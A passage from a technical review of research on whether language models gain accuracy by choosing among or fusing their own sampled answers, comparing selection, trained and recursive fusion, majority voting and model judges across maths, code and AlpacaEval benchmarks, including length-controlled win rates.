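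The formula shows that picking helps only if the answers a model picks are right more often than its ordinary answers. People often state this condition loosely, as the model recognizing right answers better than it produces them, but its verdicts don't have to be right more often than its answers. If a model is right 90% of the time but correctly judges only 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, 97% of the answers it accepts are still right.

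Beating a majority vote is harder than beating a random pick, because the vote is already evidence of which answer is right. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that to overturn a three-to-one vote on GSM8K, a checker must be at least 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. When the small models checked their own answers, the ratio was 1.6. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 47.5 with the same prompt. The table gives the selector quality calculated from their accuracy figures.

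| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| The same small model as checker | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b as checker | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The small models did worse as checkers than a plain vote on all three benchmarks. They often looked at the right evidence but misread it. One quoted the condition that a girl earns $4 for each mowing "after the first 4 times", then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. The success of the larger checker, gpt-oss-120b, shows that the candidate answers included correct ones, but it isn't self-improvement. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test whether gpt-oss-120b would have done better by answering the questions itself.

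Whether checking an answer is easier than generating one depends on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between the two. The computational kind is the sudoku case. In an extreme example from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a network that visit every point once) but could not generate a single correct one. The aesthetic kind is the ability to prefer good writing without being able to produce it, which no answer key can measure. The factual kind is the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it.

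The evidence on facts conflicts. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts and found that every model could verify a fact before it could produce it. Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve their own answers on factual questions. The results probably differ because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on false statements that someone else had supplied, whereas a model choosing among its own answers must judge its own mistakes, which are the wrong answers it already finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model trained on an updated fact gives the new answer but may confirm both the new and the old one, which leaves it no basis for choosing between them.

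### Self-[In]Correct and the tests since

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known direct test of the gap. The researchers had each model write several answers to a question at a temperature of 0.7. They scored one answer picked at random, then showed the model all its answers, told it to choose the best, and scored its choice. The second score minus the first is *Q* − *M*, the numerator of the selector-quality formula. They tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, on maths, trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following.

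In 54 of 56 tests, models choosing among their own answers did not do significantly better than picking one at random. The average difference was −0.76 points on maths and −0.99 on trivia. The two exceptions were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. Adding more worked examples to the prompt made little difference, but replacing the wrong candidate answers with obviously wrong ones helped a great deal.

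Jiang and colleagues concluded that models are not reliably better at discriminating among their answers than at generating them. This was a fair summary of the models they tested, but a small difference between *Q* and *M* has two possible causes. The model may be a poor judge, or its candidates may be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so choosing among them barely changes the score. GPT-4-turbo already scored 93.6% on the maths problems, so perfect selection could have added at most 6.4 points. The strongest models also had small positive differences on nearly every task, which suggested that the result might not hold for stronger models.

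Reasoning models complicate the question because many check their work before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least when they verified their own answers. In the Qwen families, reasoning training made models better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that a separate check adds little when the model has already checked. If so, a single answer already includes the benefit of self-checking, and a selector can add less.

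Two 2026 results are more favorable to self-selection. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models practical command-line tasks, with 32 attempts at each. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 then scored the logs of its own attempts and picked the best. Its selector quality was 0.74 on one benchmark and 0.52 on a harder one. On the first benchmark, selecting this way would raise its success rate from 72.8% to about 87%. The small Qwen3.5-9B reached only 0.28 and 0.41 on its own attempts. On one task, it succeeded in one of 32 attempts but marked 31 as successes. The logs contain error messages and test output, which give the selector evidence that a bare maths solution wouldn't.

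In *V1* (2026), a model compared its own candidate solutions in pairs. On hard problems, this raised accuracy from 40.2% for one sample to 63.9%. Pairs may be easier to judge because two conflicting solutions can't both be right, so the model can look for where they differ.

The newest models still miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on maths solutions that had correct answers but broken reasoning, such as a missing step or a circular argument. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 caught only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. Human volunteers, given an easier subset, solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws. The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the solution's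 answer matched theirs.

This habit does not directly lower a selector's score on a maths benchmark, since a right answer scores whatever the reasoning behind it. But when the model's own solution is wrong, it tends to approve any candidate with the same error, and the check amounts to one more vote. This may partly explain why selectors struggle on hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as verifiers and found that they accepted right answers less often as problems got harder, whereas their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend.

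The finding in Self-[In]Correct therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Some current models pick well among their own answers, particularly when the answers come with evidence or the model can compare them directly. But we can't assume this ability in a new model or on a new task without measuring it.

### Sharpening

A model that can pick its better answers can also learn to give them first. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. A sharpened model is one that approximately returns

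$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* runs over possible answers, and *r*<sub>self</sub> is a score that comes from the original model alone. It could be a judge's mark. For their theory, Huang and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole answer.

Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable answer because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.30. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses it. In general, finding the most probable answer can be extremely slow, although computing the probability of any given answer is easy. This generation-verification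 gap is a mathematical property of the model and doesn't depend on the subject of the question.

Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. This often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. They then trained some of the models on the chosen answers, and part of the improvement remained when those models gave only one answer. Because the training changed the weights, this was a gain in the first of the four senses, and it required no outside feedback.

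According to the theory, training on selected answers works only if the original model gives good answers enough probability, because the model can't select answers it never samples. In principle, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement.

The 100-question example shows how sharpening can reduce coverage. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on one of its own solutions that reached the majority answer. Suppose this worked perfectly on the 100 questions, so that a single answer became as good as a vote of five. One sample would then score 60.4 instead of 57, using a fifth as many samples as voting. But the score on the hardest questions would fall to 0.3, and coverage with five samples would drop from 82 to about 71, leaving fewer right answers for any later selector to find.

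Song and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the cycle of checking and training. The gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less diverse. They also warn that a model may score higher after this training only because it has learned the format the benchmark expects.

### Right answers when every candidate is wrong

Fusion could in principle go beyond coverage. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports a striking case from a maths competition. The problem is to count the triples of non-negative whole numbers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. Three workers answered 2, 100 and 200, all wrong. One had simplified the equation correctly, and another had found that it factorizes as

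$$(a-100)(b-100)(c-100) = 0$$

so at least one of the numbers must be 100. Only the counting was left. Each of the three numbers can be the 100, with 201 ways to split the remaining 200, and the triple of three 100s then appears three times instead of once. That gives 3 × 201 − 2 = 601, which is the answer the system returned.

But the system might have solved the problem from scratch, as with the £32.40 in the pen problem. Farmanfarmaian (2026) devised a control for this in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*. A fuser sees the problem and four candidates, while the same model, with the same settings and output limit, solves the problem again without seeing the candidates. If the candidates are useful, the fuser should do better.

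On competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the fuser was right 15.5% of the time when all four candidates were wrong, while a fresh attempt was right 27.7% of the time. When the fuser was wrong, it usually gave one of the wrong answers it had been shown. A reader who saw only the 15.5% would credit fusion with a new ability, because the fuser solved problems that no candidate had solved, but ignoring the candidates would have worked better.

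The model could combine partial results when the task was easy enough. In an artificial test where each of two wrong candidates contained half of the answer, the fuser succeeded 76.7% of the time and the fresh attempt never did. The result on the competition problems is also limited, since only about 20 problems separated the two methods. The fuser wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for the fresh attempt, so it may have failed partly because it did much less work of its own. A larger model, or one trained to fuse answers as in Zhao and colleagues' work, might behave differently.

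The candidates did help when at least two of the four were right. Fusion then reached 88.7%, compared with 59.7% for a fresh attempt, but a plain vote reached 96.0% without another model call. When exactly one candidate was right, fusion reached 67.2% and the vote 15.6%. When the system is in use, there is no way to tell which case applies without already knowing which candidates are right.

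## Gains on tasks with checkable answers

When a program marks the answers, a higher score means more correct answers, apart from noise and occasional answers the program fails to read. The gain may still come only from picking the most common answer, if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The most useful comparison in each study is therefore with a majority vote.

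### One round of fusion

Li and colleagues tested Self-MoA on three benchmarks, using small models that newer ones have since overtaken. MMLU-redux has 3,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. CRUX has 800 short Python functions, and the model has to work out each one's input or output. The MATH test set has 5,000 competition problems. For each benchmark, they took the strongest of three models, sampled six answers per question, and had either the same model or Qwen2-7B combine them.

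| Benchmark | Model that wrote the candidates | Single answer | Fused by the same model | Fused by Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-redux | Qwen2-7B | 66.2 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| CRUX | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 49.5 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2-Math-7B | 69.6 | 69.8 | 68.4 |

Self-MoA gained about three points on two benchmarks and almost nothing on MATH, compared with 12.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model does the grading. The best MATH result comes from a limited test. Qwen2-Math-7B can take in only 4,096 tokens, so Li and colleagues shortened its answers and fused three instead of six. Qwen2-7B, which solves 53.8% of the problems by itself, made the stronger model's answers slightly worse. On MMLU-redux and CRUX, Li and colleagues increased the number of samples from six to 30, and accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they added more.

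The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote, although multiple-choice answers are easy to count. A vote might have produced the same three-point gain with one fewer model call.

The tests of Generative Self-Aggregation, by a different Li and colleagues, do include voting. Every method gets four model calls, so voting uses four candidate answers, while fusion uses three and the fourth call combines them. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and GPQA contains very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

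| Model | Benchmark | Greedy answer | Vote of four | Choosing from three | Fusing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 82.5 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 29.3 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPQA | 32.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 93.5 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | MATH | 76.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPQA | 41.1 | 40.4 | 38.4 | 42.2 |
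| Gemma 2 9B | GPQA | 31.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPQA | 39.5 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 41.7 |

Including the benchmarks omitted from this table, fusing did better than voting in ten of 14 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. On average, voting gained 1.9 points over the greedy answer and fusing gained another 0.7, so voting alone provided roughly three quarters of the total gain. Noise could account for a good part of the extra 0.7, but fusing beat voting on GPQA with all four models, by 1.3 to 1.8 points, which looks like a real if modest effect. Choosing from three candidates did worse than voting in ten of the 14 comparisons.

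On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, fusing changed the four models' scores by 0, 1.0, −0.2 and 1.8 points, even though it ought to be most useful for code, where voting is awkward. Coverage was four to eight points above the greedy score, so better programs were available.

### Repeated and trained fusion

The gains are much larger when the model fuses its answers many times. Venkatraman and colleagues ran Recursive Self-Aggregation at its default settings with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared it with a majority vote over 160 samples, which takes about the same number of model calls. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, Reasoning Gym is a collection of puzzles, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

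| Benchmark | Single answer | Vote of 160 | One fusion of four | Recursive fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition and grids | 42.3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6 | – | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 47.4 |

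Voting accounts for 24 of the 29 points gained on AIME but only 8 of the 20 gained on HMMT. The remaining 12 or so points on HMMT equal almost four problems out of 30, averaged over four runs, which is hard to attribute to chance. A single fusion of four candidates, which takes five calls, did at least as well on HMMT and both sets of puzzles as the vote among 160 answers, but scored 12 points lower on AIME.

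The exception is SuperGPQA, where voting scored higher. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, and *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* reports the same pattern. Its fuser beat voting on eight of nine datasets and lost only on MedQA, a multiple-choice test. The pattern may be real, but the SuperGPQA difference is 0.8 points on 1,000 questions in a single run, and fusing beat voting on GPQA, which is also multiple-choice.

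Venkatraman and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%. That beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for hard problems, at about a tenth of the cost. This is a large gain for a reasoning model. However, the baseline was repeated revision of one answer, so the figures don't show how well voting would have done. Deep Think's total score also doesn't show how much such a mode gains from parallel attempts rather than longer reasoning.

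Training the fuser also helps. Zhao and colleagues gave their 1.7-billion-parameter fuser, AggLM, eight solutions per problem. Some came from the model AggLM was trained from and others from the larger Qwen3-8B.

| Candidates from | Benchmark | Single answer | Vote of eight | Untrained fuser | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
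| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.3 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 53.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 65.5 |

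The untrained fuser did worse than the vote on AIME and better on HMMT. AggLM beat the vote in every comparison, by 0.8 to 8.4 points. Its most telling result was on HMMT 2024, where it combined solutions from the larger model that were right 42% of the time and produced answers that were right 53% of the time. AggLM solves about 22% of these problems by itself, so it could hardly have done that with fresh attempts and must have been using the candidate solutions.

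To check whether extra maths practice could explain the gains, Zhao and colleagues trained the same model to solve the same training problems directly. Its single-answer scores changed by −1.1 to +4.7 points, leaving it far behind AggLM. The fusing call uses about 3,000 to 3,800 tokens, while each candidate solution uses more than 10,000. On three of the four competitions, fusing eight solutions beat voting over 16. *PaCoRe* (2026), which describes another trained fuser, similarly reports that its accuracy kept rising with more computation, while the accuracy of voting soon levelled off.

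Weak candidates can limit a fuser's score, though, even when the gain from combining them is large. AggLM raised the AIME 2024 score from 11.8% to 30.0% using candidates that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off. The same small model scores 50.9% in one attempt with its reasoning mode on.

### When the majority is wrong

A fuser that beats the vote on average may still spoil some answers that the vote had right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count the two effects separately. A rescue replaces a wrong majority answer with the right one, and a regression does the reverse. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions on *N* questions, the change in accuracy is

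$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

One study sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems from three open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time (95% interval 32 to 56%). Picking the right answer whenever it was present would therefore have raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points over the vote, but most of the wrong votes would have stayed wrong.

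Real aggregators recover only some of the right answers among their candidates. *PoTRE* (2026) looked at tasks on which one of four agents had the right answer and the others outvoted it. Its fuser returned the right answer in 22 to 41% of these cases, where a vote by definition returns none. Regressions can't be measured on these cases, since the vote is wrong in all of them. *HeavySkill* (2026) measured both gains and regressions on 10,000 questions with 16 candidates each. Fusion corrected many of the questions on which fewer than half the candidates were right. Where more than half were right, it succeeded over 98% of the time, compared with 100% for a majority vote.

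A rough calculation shows why the net gain over voting is often so small. Suppose the vote is right on 80 questions out of 100, and fusion changes 2% of those answers, or 1.6, from right to wrong. Of the 20 questions the vote gets wrong, 43%, or 8.6, have a correct answer among the candidates, and fusion corrects 30% of those, or 2.6. The net gain is about one question in 100. The rates come from different models and tasks, so the result is only indicative, but it is close to the 0.7-point gain of Generative Self-Aggregation. Repeated or trained fusion must do better on at least one of these rates.

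Ma and Zhang also tested what it takes to overturn a majority vote. They collected eight further answers and dropped the majority answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one, then repeated the test with thresholds of six, seven and eight. Further answers from the same model almost never overturned the vote. They usually confirmed it, and when it was wrong they mostly failed to agree on an alternative. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, the system corrected the answers to 2.6 questions in every 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Programs may help because running them adds the result of a calculation, but Ma and Zhang didn't isolate the cause.

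A second, more accurate model corrected the answers to up to nine questions in 100. But the two models together never clearly beat the second model alone, even when its final answer came from a vote among only its own eight answers.

Zhao and colleagues print one problem that AggLM solved even though every candidate was wrong. It asks for the area of a region in the form *a*√*b*, and for the sum *a* + *b*. The candidates' answers included 15, 28 and 508. AggLM worked out the area as 507√3, which gives the correct sum of 510. Because no candidate agreed, its written reasoning then raises the possibility of switching to 508 and expresses uncertainty before settling on 510. Zhao and colleagues describe this as combining useful strategies from the candidates, but the excerpts they print look at least as much like a fresh solution that AggLM kept despite the candidates' wrong answers.

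### Judges as selectors

Models do less well when they only have to pick an answer. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a judge read two solutions to a maths problem, usually from different models, and decided whether both, one or neither was right. Eight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as the judge. The large judges identified the better model overall in every pair, picking its answers more often than the weaker model's.

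The judges were far less useful for getting problems right. Letting Llama 3.1 70B choose between two models' answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over always using the stronger model's answer. With Qwen 2.5 14B as judge, the average gain was 0.9 points. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

Stephan and colleagues found a reason for the mismatch. When exactly one solution was right, the two best judges identified it 66 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But judges tended to favor the stronger model's solution even when it was wrong, and when the weaker model had the right answer, their accuracy was often below 20%. Simple classifiers given only the solutions' word choice or sequence of parts of speech could predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts. This doesn't prove that the judges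 went by style, since right and wrong solutions may also differ in style. But judging by style would explain the pattern, because fluent, orderly writing is a fair guide to which model is better but a poor guide to whether that model got a particular problem wrong.

If all the candidates come from one model, even that guide is mostly missing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested this case with a benchmark called JETTS. Eight models each wrote ten answers per question, one greedy and nine sampled, and ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters picked among them. The measure is

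$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where each *p* is the average score of the answers that the judge, greedy decoding or a perfect selector returns. It resembles selector quality, but the starting point is the greedy answer, which was better than an average sample. Picking at random therefore scores −0.19. The best judge scored 0.18 across all the tasks, which means it captured less than a fifth of the possible gain, and four of the ten did worse than just returning the greedy answer.

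On maths, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. Two judges beat it on GSM8K, but both had 70 billion parameters and did so only when judging weaker models' answers. On code, most judges made results worse, and judges that were larger relative to the model they judged were no more helpful.

JETTS predates the stronger selectors of 2026, such as GLM-5.2 choosing among its own command-line attempts, so its results don't establish what current models can do. But the same weakness appears wherever researchers compare judging answers with choosing the most common one on the same kind of candidates. Venkatraman and colleagues had Qwen3-4B verify 160 of its own solutions to each AIME problem. Averaging the accuracy of the solutions it accepted raised the score from 43.9% to 48.2%, while choosing the most common answer gave 68.3%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, a reward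 model with 72 billion parameters picked worse answers than voting did on three of four competitions.

### Why samples from one model share errors

Voting can discard mistakes only if they are spread across different answers. Candidate answers from one model all come from the same weights, so a model that rounds down the number of packs of pens once is likely to do so again, and extra samples will mostly repeat the mistake.

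Numerical estimates make this easy to see. If a model's guesses miss the true value by *b* on average and scatter around their own average with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of *N* independent guesses is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

More guesses shrink the second term but not the first. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three vision models estimate the weight of people and objects from photographs, with 15 guesses at each of five temperatures. The variety from temperature brought no significant benefit, but combining the three models helped. For one photograph, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the median came closer than any single model.

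Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer. If *n* of the samples for a problem are wrong, and *n<sub>a</sub>* of these give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. In the pen problem, three of the five wrong answers were £28.80 and the other two differed from that and from each other, so the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3.

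Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so Althoubi could isolate the effect of reasoning. The two models had 8 and 32 billion parameters, and each answered every problem eight times. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. So when this model reasons and still gets a problem wrong, two of its wrong answers agree about half the time, even though they could be almost any number. Models make fewer mistakes when they reason, which could have skewed the comparison towards harder problems, but the difference remained when Althoubi used only problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

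Reasoning also leaves fewer problems for a vote to decide. Turning it on cut the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. The reasoning models were already around 95% accurate, so they gained only 1.1 points.

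Giving more weight to answers the model seemed surer of didn't solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote once he corrected for the number of tests. The weighted votes picked a different answer from the plain vote in only 1.5% of cases.

When samples share errors, adding more of them cannot bring the failure rate below a certain level. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this with a common shock, an event that makes all the samples succeed or fail together. In its example, a model's single answers fail about 16% of the time. If a common shock decides the outcome a fifth of the time, a very large vote still fails about 3% of the time (a fifth of 16%). If it decides the outcome half the time, the vote fails 8% of the time. Letting one agent think for longer also brings failures down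 towards 8% in the example. Voting is therefore the better use of the budget in the first case, and longer thinking is better in the second.

A fuser isn't bound by this floor in principle, because it can reject an answer that all the candidates share. But the candidates can also mislead it. Farmanfarmaian's fuser did worse than a fresh attempt on problems where all four candidates were wrong. A model may also gain less from fusing its own answers than from fusing another model's. In the Self-MoA results, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on MMLU-redux, at 66.2% and 66.4%, but Qwen2-7B reached 69.0% when it fused six of its own answers and 71.3% when it fused six of Llama's. Llama's answers may just have been more varied, but a fuser probably catches more of the writer's mistakes when it doesn't share them.

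### Why open-ended work may be different

These results establish that a model can get more problems right by combining its own answers, and that repeated or trained fusion can do better than voting. They come mostly from maths, where answers are short and two candidates can match exactly. Such agreement helps both fusion and voting, but it is weaker evidence for code. In *DIANOIA* (2026), a vote among five answers gained only 2.0 points on MBPP and 0.5 on a test of function calling. Open-ended answers hardly ever match. They also have no answer key like the one used to train AggLM, so a developer training a fuser for such work would have to base the reward on a model's ratings instead.

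Open-ended work could equally gain more than work with checkable answers. If one answer to a sum is already right, combining it with others can't make it more correct, but combining five reports can bring together facts that each found only some of. *KARL* (2026), which describes an agent for knowledge tasks, reports that on one of its benchmarks, the answer made by combining five attempts was better than any single attempt 23.7% of the time. How much this result matters depends on how accurately the answers were scored.

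JETTS gives some reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions that judges had prompted, and found judges giving high marks to answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow, and criticizing correct answers over minor points of style. The benchmark also includes two tests of following instructions. Every way of using the judges to pick an answer raised the average score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers, but none raised it on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions. The two tests contain different kinds of requests, so the grader may not be the only reason for the difference.

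## Gains on tasks graded by another model

Fusion became widely known through AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. For each instruction, a grader based on GPT-4 compares the system's answer with one from GPT-4 Preview, a late-2023 model, and estimates the probability that it would prefer the system's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Preview scores 50.

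In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of 65.1% for Mixture-of-Agents with six open models and three layers. GPT-4o, the strongest single model in their comparison, scored 57.5%, and the best of the six open models scored 51.3%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but much of the later work on fusion builds on the result because a group of weaker models appeared to have beaten a stronger one. The lead was less clear on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten. The mixture scored 9.25, GPT-4o 9.19 and GPT-4 Turbo 9.31.

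Wang and colleagues also varied the number and source of the candidates. In this test, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat fused them in a single step.

| Candidates fused | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| 6 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

The "one model" appears to have been Qwen itself, since another table in the paper gives the same 56.7 for Qwen as the source of the candidates. If so, this is self-fusion, and it raised Qwen's score by 12.8 points, from 43.9 for an ordinary answer to 56.7 with six candidates. But 3.9 of those points came from showing Qwen a single earlier answer and having it write a new one, which is revision rather than combination. The other 8.9 came from adding more candidates, with 6.7 from the second and 2.2 from the remaining four together.

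Qwen did even better with six answers from Llama 3 70B, reaching 60.6, although Llama alone scores only 34.4. A model's own win rate apparently doesn't predict well how useful its answers are to a fuser.

### Correcting for length

All the AlpacaEval figures above are length-controlled win rates. Model graders tend to prefer longer answers, so a system can raise its win rate by writing more. In 2024 Yann Dubois and others introduced a correction, which fits a statistical model to the grader's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that the grader prefers the system's answer is

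$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,d)}}$$

where *d* measures how much longer the system's answer is than the reference answer, *b* is the effect of length on the grader, and *a* is the grader's preference for the system when the lengths are equal. The full version also allows for the difficulty of each instruction. The length-controlled win rate is what the model predicts with *d* set to zero. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and the extra length contributes 0.5, the raw win rate is about 67% and the controlled one about 55%.

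The correction makes a large difference to Wang and colleagues' results.

| System | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, GPT-4o as final fuser | 78.7 | 65.7 |
| WizardLM 8x22B alone | 62.3 | 51.3 |
| Mixture, Qwen1.5-110B as final fuser | 59.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4 Preview (the reference) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 33.8 | 43.9 |

WizardLM alone beats the standard mixture, which includes WizardLM, by 2.5 points on raw win rate but trails it by 13.8 when length is controlled. The length correction lowers the scores of systems that write more than GPT-4 Preview and raises the scores of those that write less. WizardLM's answers must therefore have been long, while the mixture's were on average shorter than GPT-4 Preview's, so long answers do not explain the mixture's score of 65.1.

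The mixture's answers were probably longer than Qwen's usual ones, though. The length correction adds 10.1 points to Qwen's own score but only 5.3 to the mixture's. On FLASK, a benchmark that grades 12 skills separately, Wang and colleagues also found the mixture slightly wordier, although it beat Qwen on correctness, factuality and completeness.

Raw win rates can greatly overstate improvement, as the version with GPT-4o as final fuser shows. Changing the final fuser from Qwen to GPT-4o raised the raw score by 18.9 points but the controlled score by only 0.6. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the mixture gained 27.4 points on the raw score and 8.2 on the controlled score, so about 70% of the apparent improvement disappears with the control.

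Length control is an imprecise correction. An answer may be longer because it includes something the user needed, and the correction then removes deserved credit. It also doesn't remove the influence of headings, tables or a confident tone, except where these go with length. Wang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled win rates and human evaluations, but that correlation is between rankings of many systems. It could be just as high if the grader overrated fused answers in particular by a few points.

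### The gain from Self-MoA

Li and colleagues fused six answers from WizardLM alone, a method they call Self-MoA, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of six models. Self-MoA's gain over WizardLM itself was 12.6 points, from a baseline of 53.1%. For that baseline, Li and colleagues used the higher of the leaderboard's figure and their own measurement.

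However, the fuser was Qwen1.5-110B, so the 12.6 points don't show that WizardLM can improve its own answers. There is some reason to doubt that it can, since it was a mediocre fuser in Wang and colleagues' tests, scoring 52.9 to Qwen's 61.3 with the same candidates. Part of the gain may also come from Qwen condensing WizardLM's answers. WizardLM supplies a lot of material, Qwen writes briefly, and a length-controlled score favors short answers that contain a lot. Readers would benefit from this, but as a result of Qwen's editing.

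Li and colleagues also ran Self-MoA with one model in both roles, using two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B that were then at the top of the leaderboard. With four candidates, one rose from 76.7 to 78.5 and the other from 72.4 to 75.0. These gains are smaller than WizardLM's, only partly because high scores leave less room to improve. Self-MoA with WizardLM multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.7, and the same factor would have taken the better Gemma model from 76.7 to about 85. A more likely explanation is that the Gemma versions had already had extra training on preferences between answers, so their single answers were close to the kind a grader scores highly.

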